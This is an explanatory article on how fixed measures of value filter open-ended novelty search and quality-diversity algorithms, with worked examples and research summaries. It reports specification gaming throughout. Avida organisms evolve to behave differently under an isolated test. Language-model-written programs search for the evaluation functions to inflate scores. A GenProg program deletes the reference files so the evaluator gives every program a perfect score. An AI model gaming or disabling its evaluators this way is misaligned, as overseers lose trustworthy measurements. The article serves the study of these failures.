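# The safety of open-ended novelty search filtered by fixed measures of value

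## How novelty search and quality-diversity work, and where fixed measures enter

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods designed to keep producing new and varied results, such as robot gaits, images, mazes or computer programs, with no single final target. The field grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, and is modeled on biological evolution. Novelty search, one of its best-known algorithms, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms collect many different solutions and try to keep the best example of each kind.

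An open-ended search program cannot keep everything it generates. A salience criterion is any measure of value that decides which outputs the program keeps, ranks or breeds from, and an evaluator is the program, model or person that applies it. A criterion is fixed if the designers set it before the search and do not change it while the search runs. The safety question is whether fixed criteria can steer a generator whose outputs nobody foresaw. The typical failure is an exploit, which is a solution that scores well on the criterion but does not serve the purpose the designers chose the criterion for.

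### Evolutionary search and the Picbreeder car

Most of these methods are evolutionary algorithms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reduces such an algorithm to copying, variation and selection. The program holds a population of genomes, data structures that each encode one candidate. It copies some genomes, changes the copies at random, tests the resulting candidates and selects a few to copy next. Engineers usually select candidates with a fitness function, a formula that scores each one. To evolve a walking robot, an engineer might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and copy the controllers with the highest scores.

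The path to a good solution may pass through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. A fitness function that rewarded separation would reject that step. Lehman and Stanley call such a function deceptive, and they call the intermediate forms it fails to reward stepping stones.

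Kenneth Stanley, then a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, came to this view after an episode on Picbreeder, a website he and his students had built. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* dates the episode to 2007. The site showed visitors 15 variations on an image. When they clicked on one, usually the most interesting, the site mutated the small network that had drawn it to produce 15 more. Stanley picked an image that looked like an alien's face. He recalls in his 2014 slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, that he wanted more alien faces, but the eyes moved down the image and became wheels, and he ended up with a car. He would never have chosen the face if he had been looking for a car, and he could choose it only because another user had already bred it.

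When Stanley traced the ancestry of other striking images on Picbreeder, he found that nearly all of them had descended from images that looked quite different. Automatic evolution typically gave terrible results when it used a finished Picbreeder image as the target and scored candidates by their resemblance to it, even after 30,000 generations. People had kept the intermediate images because they found them interesting. Nobody had a formula for interestingness, so researchers used novelty as a stand-in.

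### Novelty search

Novelty search keeps the evolutionary loop and replaces the fitness function. After testing a candidate, the program reduces what the candidate did to a behaviour descriptor, the few numbers by which it decides whether two solutions are different. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor might be the coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The program then compares this behaviour with those of the current population and of the archive, the stored set of past solutions that were novel when they appeared. It finds the k nearest behaviours and takes the mean distance to them:

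ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, dist is a measure of difference suited to the task, and k is a number the experimenter chooses by trial. If k is 3 and the neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 6, the novelty score is 3. A candidate whose score exceeds a set threshold enters the archive permanently, and the candidates with the highest scores reproduce. The goal does not affect selection, but the program still checks each candidate against it to determine when to stop.

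Lehman and Stanley use a two-legged robot to explain why novelty search differs from aimless wandering. Early candidates fall over, and the program rewards those that fall in a new way. Once the archive holds the few simple ways to fall, a candidate can score highly only by staying up for a while. In their maze and walking tests, novelty search outperformed selection for progress towards the goal.

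A behaviour's novelty score drops as the archive fills around it, so the ranking of candidates keeps changing, but the descriptor and the distance function stay fixed. If the descriptor records only where a robot ends up, two controllers that bring it to the same spot count as one behaviour, however different their routes. Grouping controllers this way makes the search feasible because it reduces a vast space of genomes to a manageable space of behaviours. It also means that a difference the designer left out of the descriptor has no effect on the search. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain".

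### Quality-diversity and the MAP-Elites loop

Unlike novelty search, quality-diversity (QD) algorithms rank solutions by quality, but only against similar ones. In the formulation of *Quality Diversity* (2016), the experimenter divides the space of behaviours into niches, and the algorithm tries to maximise a quality measure Q within each niche, treating all niches as equally important.

The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features of interest, then cuts each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. A designer of robots might ask for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. The program fills some cells with randomly generated solutions and then repeats these steps:

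1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its solution as the parent.
2. Copy the parent and mutate the copy.
3. Test the copy, recording its features and its performance.
4. Find the cell that matches those features.
5. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant, which the program then discards.

The grid serves as both the archive and the breeding population. A mediocre solution in a rarely visited cell survives because no similar solution has scored higher, and its mutated offspring may be the best solution in some distant cell. Some cells are never filled, because physics rules out their combination of features or because the search never finds it.

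### Where a fixed measure acts

A designer can place a fixed measure at four points in such a system, and an error has a different effect at each.

The behaviour descriptor defines what counts as different. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) says that expert users set it, and in MAP-Elites it supplies the axes of the grid. *Quality Diversity* notes that some descriptors align with quality better than others. A robot that keeps reaching new places in a maze will eventually reach the exit, so final position aligns well. Variety in the number of legs does nothing to improve walking. With a descriptor of that sort, only the quality score separates good solutions from bad ones, and nothing offsets a flaw in the score.

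The algorithm uses the quality score to choose which of two similar solutions to keep. It replaces solutions this way thousands or millions of times in a run, and the basic version deletes each solution it replaces.

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before it may reproduce. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, report a proposal that open-ended evolution requires such a criterion, and that it must be strict enough that even the first ancestor is nontrivial. The criterion does not rank candidates, so passing by a wide margin brings no advantage. Robotics researchers also use a softer version. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a success condition marks each candidate 0 or 1, and the successful ones get priority as parents. The paper describes choosing the success condition,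 fitness and descriptor together as the main difficulty in designing such an algorithm, and says this choice normally requires an expert.

A fixed measure can be kept out of the search and used only to judge finished outputs. *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer memory. The fitness that governs its archive changes as the search proceeds, but a fixed group of human-written opponents, held out of the search, measures the quality of the results. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) used a cruder measure. It had a language model write cloud-scheduling programs, and the researchers found by inspection that some of these searched the running software for the evaluation functions and used them to try out answers. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01 and the exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything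 above 0.015. This cutoff works for the exploit they had seen, but it would also discard a genuine program that scored that high, and it comes too late to stop an exploit from producing variants during the search.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer wants robots that walk. The descriptor is the robot's height and weight at the start of a short trial, each divided into three bands, which gives nine cells. The quality score is the robot's average speed over the trial. All the numbers here are invented.

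Candidate A is short and light, and crawls with a score of 2. Its cell is empty, so the program stores it. Candidate B is tall and light, and walks slowly with a score of 3. Its cell is also empty, so the program stores it too. The program then picks B as a parent, and mutation produces candidate C, which is equally tall and light but has stiff legs. C cannot walk, but it falls over fast enough to score 8. Tall creatures that fell over instead of walking evolved in Karl Sims's 1994 simulations, as Lehman and colleagues recount. C belongs in B's cell and has a higher score, so the program deletes B, the only tall robot that could walk. In the next round, the program picks C as the parent and produces candidate D, which is a little heavier. D falls over in the same way and scores 7, and its cell is empty.

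| | Light | Middling weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A, crawls, 2 | empty | empty |
| Medium height | empty | empty | empty |
| Tall | C, topples, 8 (B, walks, 3, deleted) | D, topples, 7 | empty |

The run has improved by the usual statistics, with the archive growing from two occupied cells to three and the sum of its scores rising from 5 to 17. But two of the three possible parents are now exploits, so the next offspring has a two-in-three chance of descending from an exploit.

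The grid offers some protection. A survives because C never competes with it. C also had only an even chance of becoming a parent, since MAP-Elites picks among occupied cells without regard to score. If the program had picked parents in proportion to score, C's chance would have been 80 per cent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the extreme case, in which one exploit with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents and its strategy spreads through the population until further search is meaningless. The paper's remedy is a separate AI agent that reads each candidate's code after scoring and bars suspected exploits from reproducing.

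Applying a measure at a different point would have changed the outcome. A minimal criterion that a robot must be upright at the end of the trial would have excluded C and D and saved B. A judge who watched the finished robots would have rejected C and D, but B would still be gone. If the descriptor had recorded height at the end of the trial, C would have counted as short and deleted A instead.

### Three levels of objective

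The engineer in this example wanted one thing and selected for another. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which such gaps can arise. The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind, which tacitly includes doing no harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are whatever the agents in effect pursue, and they arise only when the search produces agents that can learn.

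Biological evolution illustrates explicit incentives and agent incentives. Its explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but humans pursue substitutes such as food and sex, which served reproduction in ancestral conditions but do not always do so now, as obesity and birth control show. A robot controller that does not learn has no agent incentives in this sense, so for much of the QD literature only the gap between the ideal objective and explicit incentives matters.

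Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap is harder to manage in open-ended search than in ordinary optimisation. An experimenter who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, which is nearly the same as the goal, but one who hopes an open-ended process will produce intelligence rewards something else, such as survival in a simulated world, guessing at which pressures will eventually lead there. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and incentives but doesn't directly control what is produced. Small changes in the starting conditions may also affect the process in ways nobody can predict.

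The argument fits some algorithms better than others. It fits pure novelty search well, since the explicit incentive does not include the goal. In MAP-Elites the quality score may be as direct as in any optimiser, and the indirectness comes from the stepping stones, which the user does not choose. Ecoffet and colleagues rely more on analogy than experiment, and their analogies include both successes and failures. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and left the pest alone. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, and they do not treat every gap between levels as a fault. They think much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped serving only evolution's explicit incentive.

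Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, count a system as open-ended only if, for any observer who stops learning at some point, it will later produce things that the observer finds harder to predict. A criterion fixed before the search resembles such an observer. It may guide the search well at first but fail on later outputs, and finding one output safe does not show that later ones are safe. Not every fixed criterion will fail this way, though. A rule that recognises checkmate works just as well on a chess game that nobody could have predicted.

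### Exploits and valid surprises

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Evolutionary search automatically optimises whatever measure it is given, and Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole in the measure is often easier to find than the result the experimenter wanted. Machine learning researchers usually call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using an AI system for mathematical discovery, defines reward hacking as maximising the evaluation function without useful progress towards the intended goal.

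Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, so it depends on what the experimenter expected, and both exploits and valid solutions can be surprising. Their 32 anecdotes, selected from 90 submissions, fall into four groups. Two consist mostly of exploits, in which evolution satisfied a badly chosen fitness function or took advantage of a bug in the simulator or hardware. The other two contain valid solutions that either went beyond what the experimenter thought possible or resembled solutions in nature. Lehman and colleagues judge that badly chosen fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise, but volunteered anecdotes cannot establish how often each kind occurs.

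Whether a result is an exploit or a clever answer depends on the engineer's purpose, which the score does not contain. The same toppling robot, with the same score, is an exploit if the engineer wanted a machine that walks, but a clever answer if the engineer wanted a disposable probe that covers a few metres quickly by any means. Experimenters often discover what they meant only when a result violates it, because experts leave out of a fitness function whatever seems too obvious to state.

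A designer therefore cannot suppress exploits by making the search less inventive without also losing valid surprises. DeepMind (2020) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. When the specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate way around it, where a weaker one would have produced something closer to the intended result. Specifying the task correctly thus matters more as algorithms improve. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) extends this point to searches that write whole programs, which can exploit a wider range of mechanisms than a robot's gait can. When designers respond by adding learned evaluators to the loop, the search can exploit those too.

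## Robots in mazes: novelty search with a pass-or-fail condition

Lehman and Stanley's *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) introduced novelty search with an experiment on simulated robots in mazes. Their 2011 paper repeats the results and adds several variations, including one that lets the robots leave the maze.

### The robot and the mazes

The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions. Four radar sensors act as a rough compass, each firing when the goal lies within its section of the surroundings. A small neural network converts these readings into two outputs, one to turn the robot and one to drive it. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Each robot has 400 time steps, and it solves the maze if it finishes within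 five units of the goal. A run stops at the first solution or after 250,000 evaluations.

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing parents. Goal-directed search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. Novelty search used the finishing point as the behaviour descriptor and compared it with its 15 nearest neighbours. The third method gave every robot a random score. The robots could sense the direction of the goal under all three methods, so novelty search excluded the goal only from the choice of parents.

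| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, and goal-directed search needed 56,334. Novelty search also found simpler controllers, with about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for goal-directed search.

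### Deception in the hard maze

The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal in a straight line but do not lead to it. Under goal-directed search, robots that drive into these dead ends get high scores and become parents. The true route passes through places farther from the goal, so a robot that gets only partway along it scores worse than robots stuck in the dead ends and leaves few offspring. This is deception in the sense introduced earlier. Because of it, goal-directed search solved the maze about as often as random selection did.

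Novelty search escapes dead ends because robots that finish in one get lower novelty scores as more of them finish there. A robot that finishes somewhere unvisited soon outscores them, even if it is farther from the goal. Lehman and Stanley plotted where robots finished in typical runs. The points were spread fairly evenly through the maze under novelty search but bunched around the dead ends under goal-directed search.

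Both scores use only the finishing point, so novelty search did not win by having more information. Lehman and Stanley then tried other descriptors. When they recorded 200 positions along each robot's path, the search worked about as well as before. A coarser descriptor did little harm as long as it grouped robots that were near each other. When they divided the maze into a grid and treated all finishing points in one square as the same, novelty search still solved the maze reliably, though the worst grid, four squares by four, took about three times as many evaluations. When they used the goal-directed score itself as the descriptor, it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, so a robot stuck in a dead end can lower the novelty score of one on the true route.

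### The maze with two walls removed

Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls from the hard maze, which opened it to unlimited empty space. Novelty search, which had solved the closed version almost every time, now succeeded in 5 of 100 runs. Goal-directed search had 2 successes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Outside the maze, a robot can finish somewhere new by driving off at a slightly different angle from its predecessors. This takes no skill at avoiding walls, and the robot's offspring inherit none. In the closed maze, the easy places soon filled up, and reaching the remaining ones took some navigation. The outer walls had therefore filtered the search, although nobody had designed them to.

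The wandering robots are exploits if the purpose is to learn navigation. The result comes from one maze and one descriptor, and a descriptor that treated the whole outside as a single place might well have prevented the problem. But an engineer who has seen novelty search work well in a confined setting can't assume that the same algorithm will work well in a larger one. Goal-directed search would not have helped here.

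### Adding a pass-or-fail condition

In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley proposed a more general remedy called minimal criteria novelty search. They took the idea from biology, where every successful organism survives long enough to reproduce, but species do so in different ways. A candidate gets its usual novelty score if it meets the minimal criterion and zero if it doesn't. For the open maze, a suitable criterion would be that the robot finish inside the original boundary, so driving off into empty space would score zero, however new the destination. In two maze experiments, they found that the new method reached solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-directed search.

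The method depends on some candidates passing. If nothing in the first population meets the condition, every candidate scores zero and the program in effect selects at random, which solved the hard maze in 4 runs out of 40. If only one or two pass, nearly all later candidates descend from them, and the search loses much of its initial variety. An engineer can avoid having no passing candidates by starting from one that already passes, but finding it usually takes a separate search. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, single out the difficulty of the condition as a factor that may affect whether an artificial world remains open-ended.

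A badly chosen condition can also bring deception back. If the engineer required every robot to finish within a short distance of the goal, robots in the dead ends would pass, while robots partway along the true route would fail. The condition would remove the same stepping stones that goal-directed search removes, and more abruptly. Requiring robots to finish inside the boundary is safer because it excludes unwanted behaviour without ruling out routes inside the maze.

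Later algorithms apply such conditions to environments as well as to robots. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes and maze-solving robots together. A robot may reproduce only if it solves a maze, and a maze may reproduce only if some robot solves it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful paths through them. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated walking robots and admits a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. The rule stays the same, but the courses that satisfy it change as the robots improve. Such rules test only difficulty, so a course that trains a dangerous habit can pass as easily as a harmless one. They also do not measure how much real innovation a run has produced, and according to *Enhanced POET*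 (2020), researchers still had no satisfying way to measure it.

### Harm during the trial

All these conditions control which candidates reproduce, but the program must run a candidate to find out whether it passes. A crash in a simulator uses only a little computing time, while on a physical machine the damage has already happened by the time the condition applies. If 1 per cent of candidates did harm when tested, a run of 250,000 evaluations would include 2,500 harmful trials, even if the condition barred every harmful candidate from reproducing.

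Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this problem, which they call selective discovery. In the simpler version, novelty search must find as many new policies (rules for choosing actions) as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. In the harder version, MAP-Elites is given lists of desirable and undesirable niches, and must find high-scoring solutions for the desirable niches without ever discovering any for the undesirable ones. Ecoffet and colleagues also ask how much would have to be sacrificed to avoid unwanted solutions with a given level of confidence, but they did not run the experiment.

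The wall version is harder than it looks. Lehman and Stanley describe how novelty search produces robots that avoid walls only after it has used up the simple ways of hitting them, just as it uses up the ways to fall in their walking example. The benchmark forbids all of those early collisions, so the program would have to predict them using a map, a simulator or a model learned in safe conditions. Without any of these, even the first random controller might hit a wall.

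### Screening candidates before they run

No published work up to 2026 appears to have attempted the benchmark exactly as stated. The closest attempt is Reset-Free Quality-Diversity, which Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, tested on a simulated six-legged robot. The method works as follows:

1. The program trains several neural networks on the robot's past movements to predict what a new controller will do.
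2. It breeds and scores candidates inside this learned model, without moving the robot.
3. It discards candidates that the model predicts will leave the robot in a danger zone, and runs the most promising of the rest.
4. If the robot ends up in a danger zone anyway, the program stops exploring and picks a behaviour it has already tested to bring the robot back.

With screening for danger, the robot took an average of 1.0 step outside a circular safe area two metres in radius per run of 10,000 steps. It took 908 under plain QD and about 1,040 under a version that used a learned model without screening, so the improvement came from the screening and not from the model alone. The screened search also produced a slightly better archive than the unscreened one in this test.

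The result does not show that the screen always keeps the robot safe. The robot still left the area in some runs. The program knew the danger zones in advance, and it tried random controllers before it had a model to screen them with. The screen also checks only where a movement ends, so a controller could in principle take the robot across a danger zone. Lim and colleagues later tested rooms with up to 15 columns, which resemble the benchmark more closely, but for those rooms they report the quality of the archives and not the number of collisions.

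Lim and colleagues also ran into a conflict between novelty and safety. The networks' predictions differ most for movements unlike any the robot has tried, which are the most informative to test and the hardest to predict. In the open circle, the program could favour novel candidates and still keep the robot almost entirely within bounds. In the rooms with columns, the researchers had it favour safe and predictable candidates instead, because they judged that favouring novelty might improve the archive slightly but would put the robot at risk.

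*Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (Smith, Lim and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a small 3D-printed robot with four legs. The robot explored a circle half a metre in radius, surrounded by a recovery zone, and a run ended early if it left both. With screening but no recovery behaviour, the robot left after roughly 100 trials on average, hardly better than with plain MAP-Elites. With recovery but no screening, it completed about 1,400 trials in two hours and built an archive as good as the full method's. The full method needed only about 600 trials, which reduces wear on the robot, but the recovery behaviour was the main reason the robot stayed in its zone.

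Recovery helps only with harm that the robot can undo, such as straying, and a robot that has broken a leg against a wall may not be able to walk back. To prevent that kind of harm, Smith and colleagues took the cruder step of limiting how far each joint could move, so that the legs would not hit the body and the robot was less likely to flip over. Like the outer walls of the maze, these limits apply to every candidate, including the first random ones, and require no prediction.

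Other researchers have moved the pass-or-fail condition into the model. *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues, 2022) uses MAP-Elites to plan a machine's next action. One of its planners breeds only from plans with no predicted safety violations, and adds random plans if it finds too few of these. The old problem of a condition that almost nothing passes can recur here, but the failures occur only inside the model. A second planner falls back on the plans with the best available trade-offs between reward and violations, so it can build on what the search has already found. Paolo and colleagues aim to minimize violations, and the machine's first episode uses random actions because no model exists yet.

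A simulator can supply the missing experience. *SafeAPT* (2022) uses MAP-Elites to build an archive in simulation, and keeps in each cell the policy with the best worst-case safety score across a range of conditions, such as different amounts of joint friction. The real robot then tries only policies that are predicted to be safe, and each trial improves the predictions. The safety of the first trials still depends on how well the simulator matches the real robot.

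In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a commercial four-legged robot learn varied gaits from five hours of real-world data. They defined upright postures as safe and trained a network to predict the long-run safety cost of each skill. The algorithm tries to keep that cost at or below zero. The network learns from the robot's own experience, so the constraint discourages falls but doesn't guarantee that the robot won't fall.

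In each of these systems, an engineer specified the danger beforehand as a zone on a map, a forbidden angle or a posture. A filter built on known dangers will not stop a robot from damaging itself in a way that nobody has described. Lim and colleagues consider only collisions with obstacles and leave other dangers to future work. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) uses human feedback to steer the search towards safer skills, so the engineer doesn't have to specify every hazard in code, but the result depends on what people notice and judge correctly.

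## Digital organisms that evaded a fixed test, and other recorded exploits

A screening test is useful only if candidates behave in the test as they will behave afterwards. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, tested self-copying programs one at a time and deleted those that had become faster. The population evolved to behave differently in the test than outside it. Ofria described the experiment to Discover (2005) and later contributed it to the collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues.

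### Self-copying programs in Avida

Ofria used Avida, a software platform he had helped write. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that each digital organism is a program, typically 50 to 1,000 instructions long, that runs on its own simulated processor. It copies its instructions one by one into new memory and splits off the copy as a separate organism, which usually replaces another member of the population. The copying command sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the correct one, so some offspring are mutants.

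In Avida, no fitness function ranks the organisms. Those that copy themselves faster take up more of the available space. The experimenter can influence the outcome by supplying numbers as input and giving organisms credit for performing certain logical operations on them. Credit determines processor time, so an organism with twice the credit executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Avida is open-ended, but it has no archive and no behaviour descriptor, so it is not novelty search.

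Ofria's experiment was part of research on high mutation rates. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the organism that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. But when the two competed at increasing mutation rates, the slower one always won once the rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its offspring. An organism can therefore succeed by copying quickly or by tolerating mutations. Ofria wanted to study tolerance alone, so he tried to stop the organisms from evolving to copy faster.

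### The isolated test

He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred. It ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and compared its copying rate with its parent's. If the mutant copied itself faster, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant joined the population. This was a fixed pass-or-fail condition like the minimal criteria in the maze experiments, except that it set a maximum.

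Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, while the numbers in the population varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test numbers. In Discover's account, they stopped processing the numbers instead. Either response would let a mutant pass the test, because an organism that skips the rewarded operations earns no extra speed and one that does not copy itself has a rate of zero. The rule had no lower limit, and adding one would have removed some of the harmful mutations whose effects Ofria wanted to study.

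The organisms needed no foresight to evade the test. Code that halted on those numbers would hardly harm an organism in the population, where other numbers came up. Once a line of organisms carried such code, the test could not detect later mutations that made them faster, because the mutants halted there too. The test deleted faster mutants that lacked the halting code and let through those that had it, so it favoured the halting code.

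Ofria and Wilke acknowledge that Avida's test environments also do not reproduce limited resources or interactions between organisms, but they find that the environments work very well in most circumstances. Researchers mostly use them to analyse organisms after a run, when the result no longer affects which organisms survive, so evolution cannot adapt to the measurement.

### Random inputs and a 50 per cent chance

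Ofria next drew the test numbers at random from the same distribution as the numbers used in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. For example, their code could have performed a task only when an input number was even.

Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p each time it runs. It passes the test if it does not perform the task, which happens with probability 1 − p. It then benefits from performing the task in its next copying cycle with probability p. The chance of both is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

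| Chance of performing the task | Chance of passing the test | Chance of passing and then performing the task in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A mutant with a 50 per cent chance of deletion faced that risk only once, because the system tested only mutants and exact copies of a survivor joined the population untested. For example, 100 mutants might each perform a task half the time and run twice as fast when they do. The test would delete 50, and the other 50 would run at 1.5 times the ordinary speed on average. If an ordinary organism left one successor per generation and these left 1.5, their numbers would grow from 50 to 75 and then to about 113. New mutations aside, the group would make up its losses in two generations and continue to grow.

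Repeating the test would not have solved the problem, because it would have favoured organisms that performed the task less often. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and deleted it for a single fast run, an organism that performed the task half the time would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. One that performed it a tenth of the time would have had a 35 per cent chance, and on the same assumptions it would still run 10 per cent faster than its rivals. Even a 1 in 1,024 chance matters in a system that tests thousands of mutants, since one survivor can found a whole population.

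### Tracking copying rates along each lineage

Ofria's third attempt succeeded. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, during the run, deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues do not analyse why this worked, but the main reason seems clear. An organism profits from speed only by copying itself quickly in the population, and doing so now led to its deletion. Its code had no separate test environment to respond to. A lucky slow run also no longer gave lasting protection, because the system would delete the organism or its descendants when they sped up later.

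The rule hardly changed between the first attempt and the third. Each version forbade organisms to be faster than their ancestors. The successful version continually measured speed in the population, which was what Ofria wanted to hold constant. He also had advantages that a robot engineer lacks. He could record everything every organism did, and an organism that briefly ran too fast caused no damage before the system deleted it.

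Other researchers have used similar filters in Avida without reporting any evasion. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), the microbiologist Richard Lenski describes testing every mutation before it enters the population, and allowing or blocking it according to its effect. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017) describes a filter that barred every mutant slower than its parent. The researchers ran it in 100 populations of 100 organisms for 100,000 generations. The filtered populations ended with a median fitness of 2.05, compared with 1.85 for unfiltered populations of the same size.

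That filter worked in the same direction as natural selection. A slow mutant that evaded it would have gained no advantage, so there was little pressure to evolve a way around it. Ofria's filter deleted the organisms that natural selection favoured, so any mutant that evaded it could spread quickly. This is probably the most important difference between the experiments. Another is that the 2017 experiment gave no rewards for logical operations, so an organism could not gain speed by processing its input numbers.

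### The 2018 collection

Stories like Ofria's had mostly circulated by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on digital evolution mailing lists and published 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The table gives an example from each of the four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The measure rewarded something the experimenter did not want | A lens system met its formal specification with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
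| Unintended debugging | A candidate scored well because of a fault in the simulator or hardware | A controller for braking aircraft produced a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator recorded as zero |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | A valid solution went beyond what the experimenter had thought likely or possible | An organism that could not sense the end of a trail counted its steps and stopped there exactly |
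| Convergence with biology | A result resembled something in nature | Parasites evolved in Tierra, an earlier system of self-copying programs |

Lehman and colleagues put Ofria's experiment in the first category, although the measure that failed was a filter and not a fitness function.

The collection cannot show how often exploits occur, because the organisers chose the stories as "greatest hits" and nobody counted the runs in which nothing unusual happened. If each of the 90 submissions came from a separate experiment, they would be 9 per cent of 1,000 experiments but only 0.09 per cent of 100,000. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the abundance and diversity of the stories suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. The diversity shows that exploits can arise in many kinds of system, but the abundance is weak evidence of how common they are without the total number of experiments.

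The true number could also be higher than the published number. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually describe the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed versions before it. Experimenters noticed several of the exploits because the scores were implausibly good, so an exploit that improved a score by 2 or 3 per cent might have escaped attention. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. This would give a rough frequency, but it would depend on self-reports and would have to separate exploits from valid surprises.

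Most of the exploits in the collection came from searches with ordinary fitness functions. None came from novelty search, which appears only in the story of the Picbreeder car. MAP-Elites produced two of the results, a robot arm that regained the use of a disabled gripper and a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Some evolved art came from an algorithm that pursued many objectives at once. The stories are therefore more relevant to the quality score in a QD algorithm than to pure novelty search.

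### How often the measures needed repair

The following four cases all used ordinary fitness functions, but differ in how much repair the measure needed. Cases in which a repair failed may be overrepresented because they make more entertaining stories.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the objects at random each generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. Some networks still scored well with almost no connections, ignoring most of their sensory input. The experimenters had presented food and poison strictly in turn, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. Randomising the order was enough to solve the problem, because networks could no longer get high scores this way and selection favoured those that learned. Randomising had not been enough for Ofria, because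 his organisms could still benefit from performing a task some of the time.

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, and its fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. For a faulty sorting program, researchers wrote tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another project, researchers limited processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

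In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the fitness function gave every program a perfect score. Most exploits raise only the score of the candidate that uses them, but this one disabled the evaluator, so the scores no longer distinguished good repairs from bad ones.

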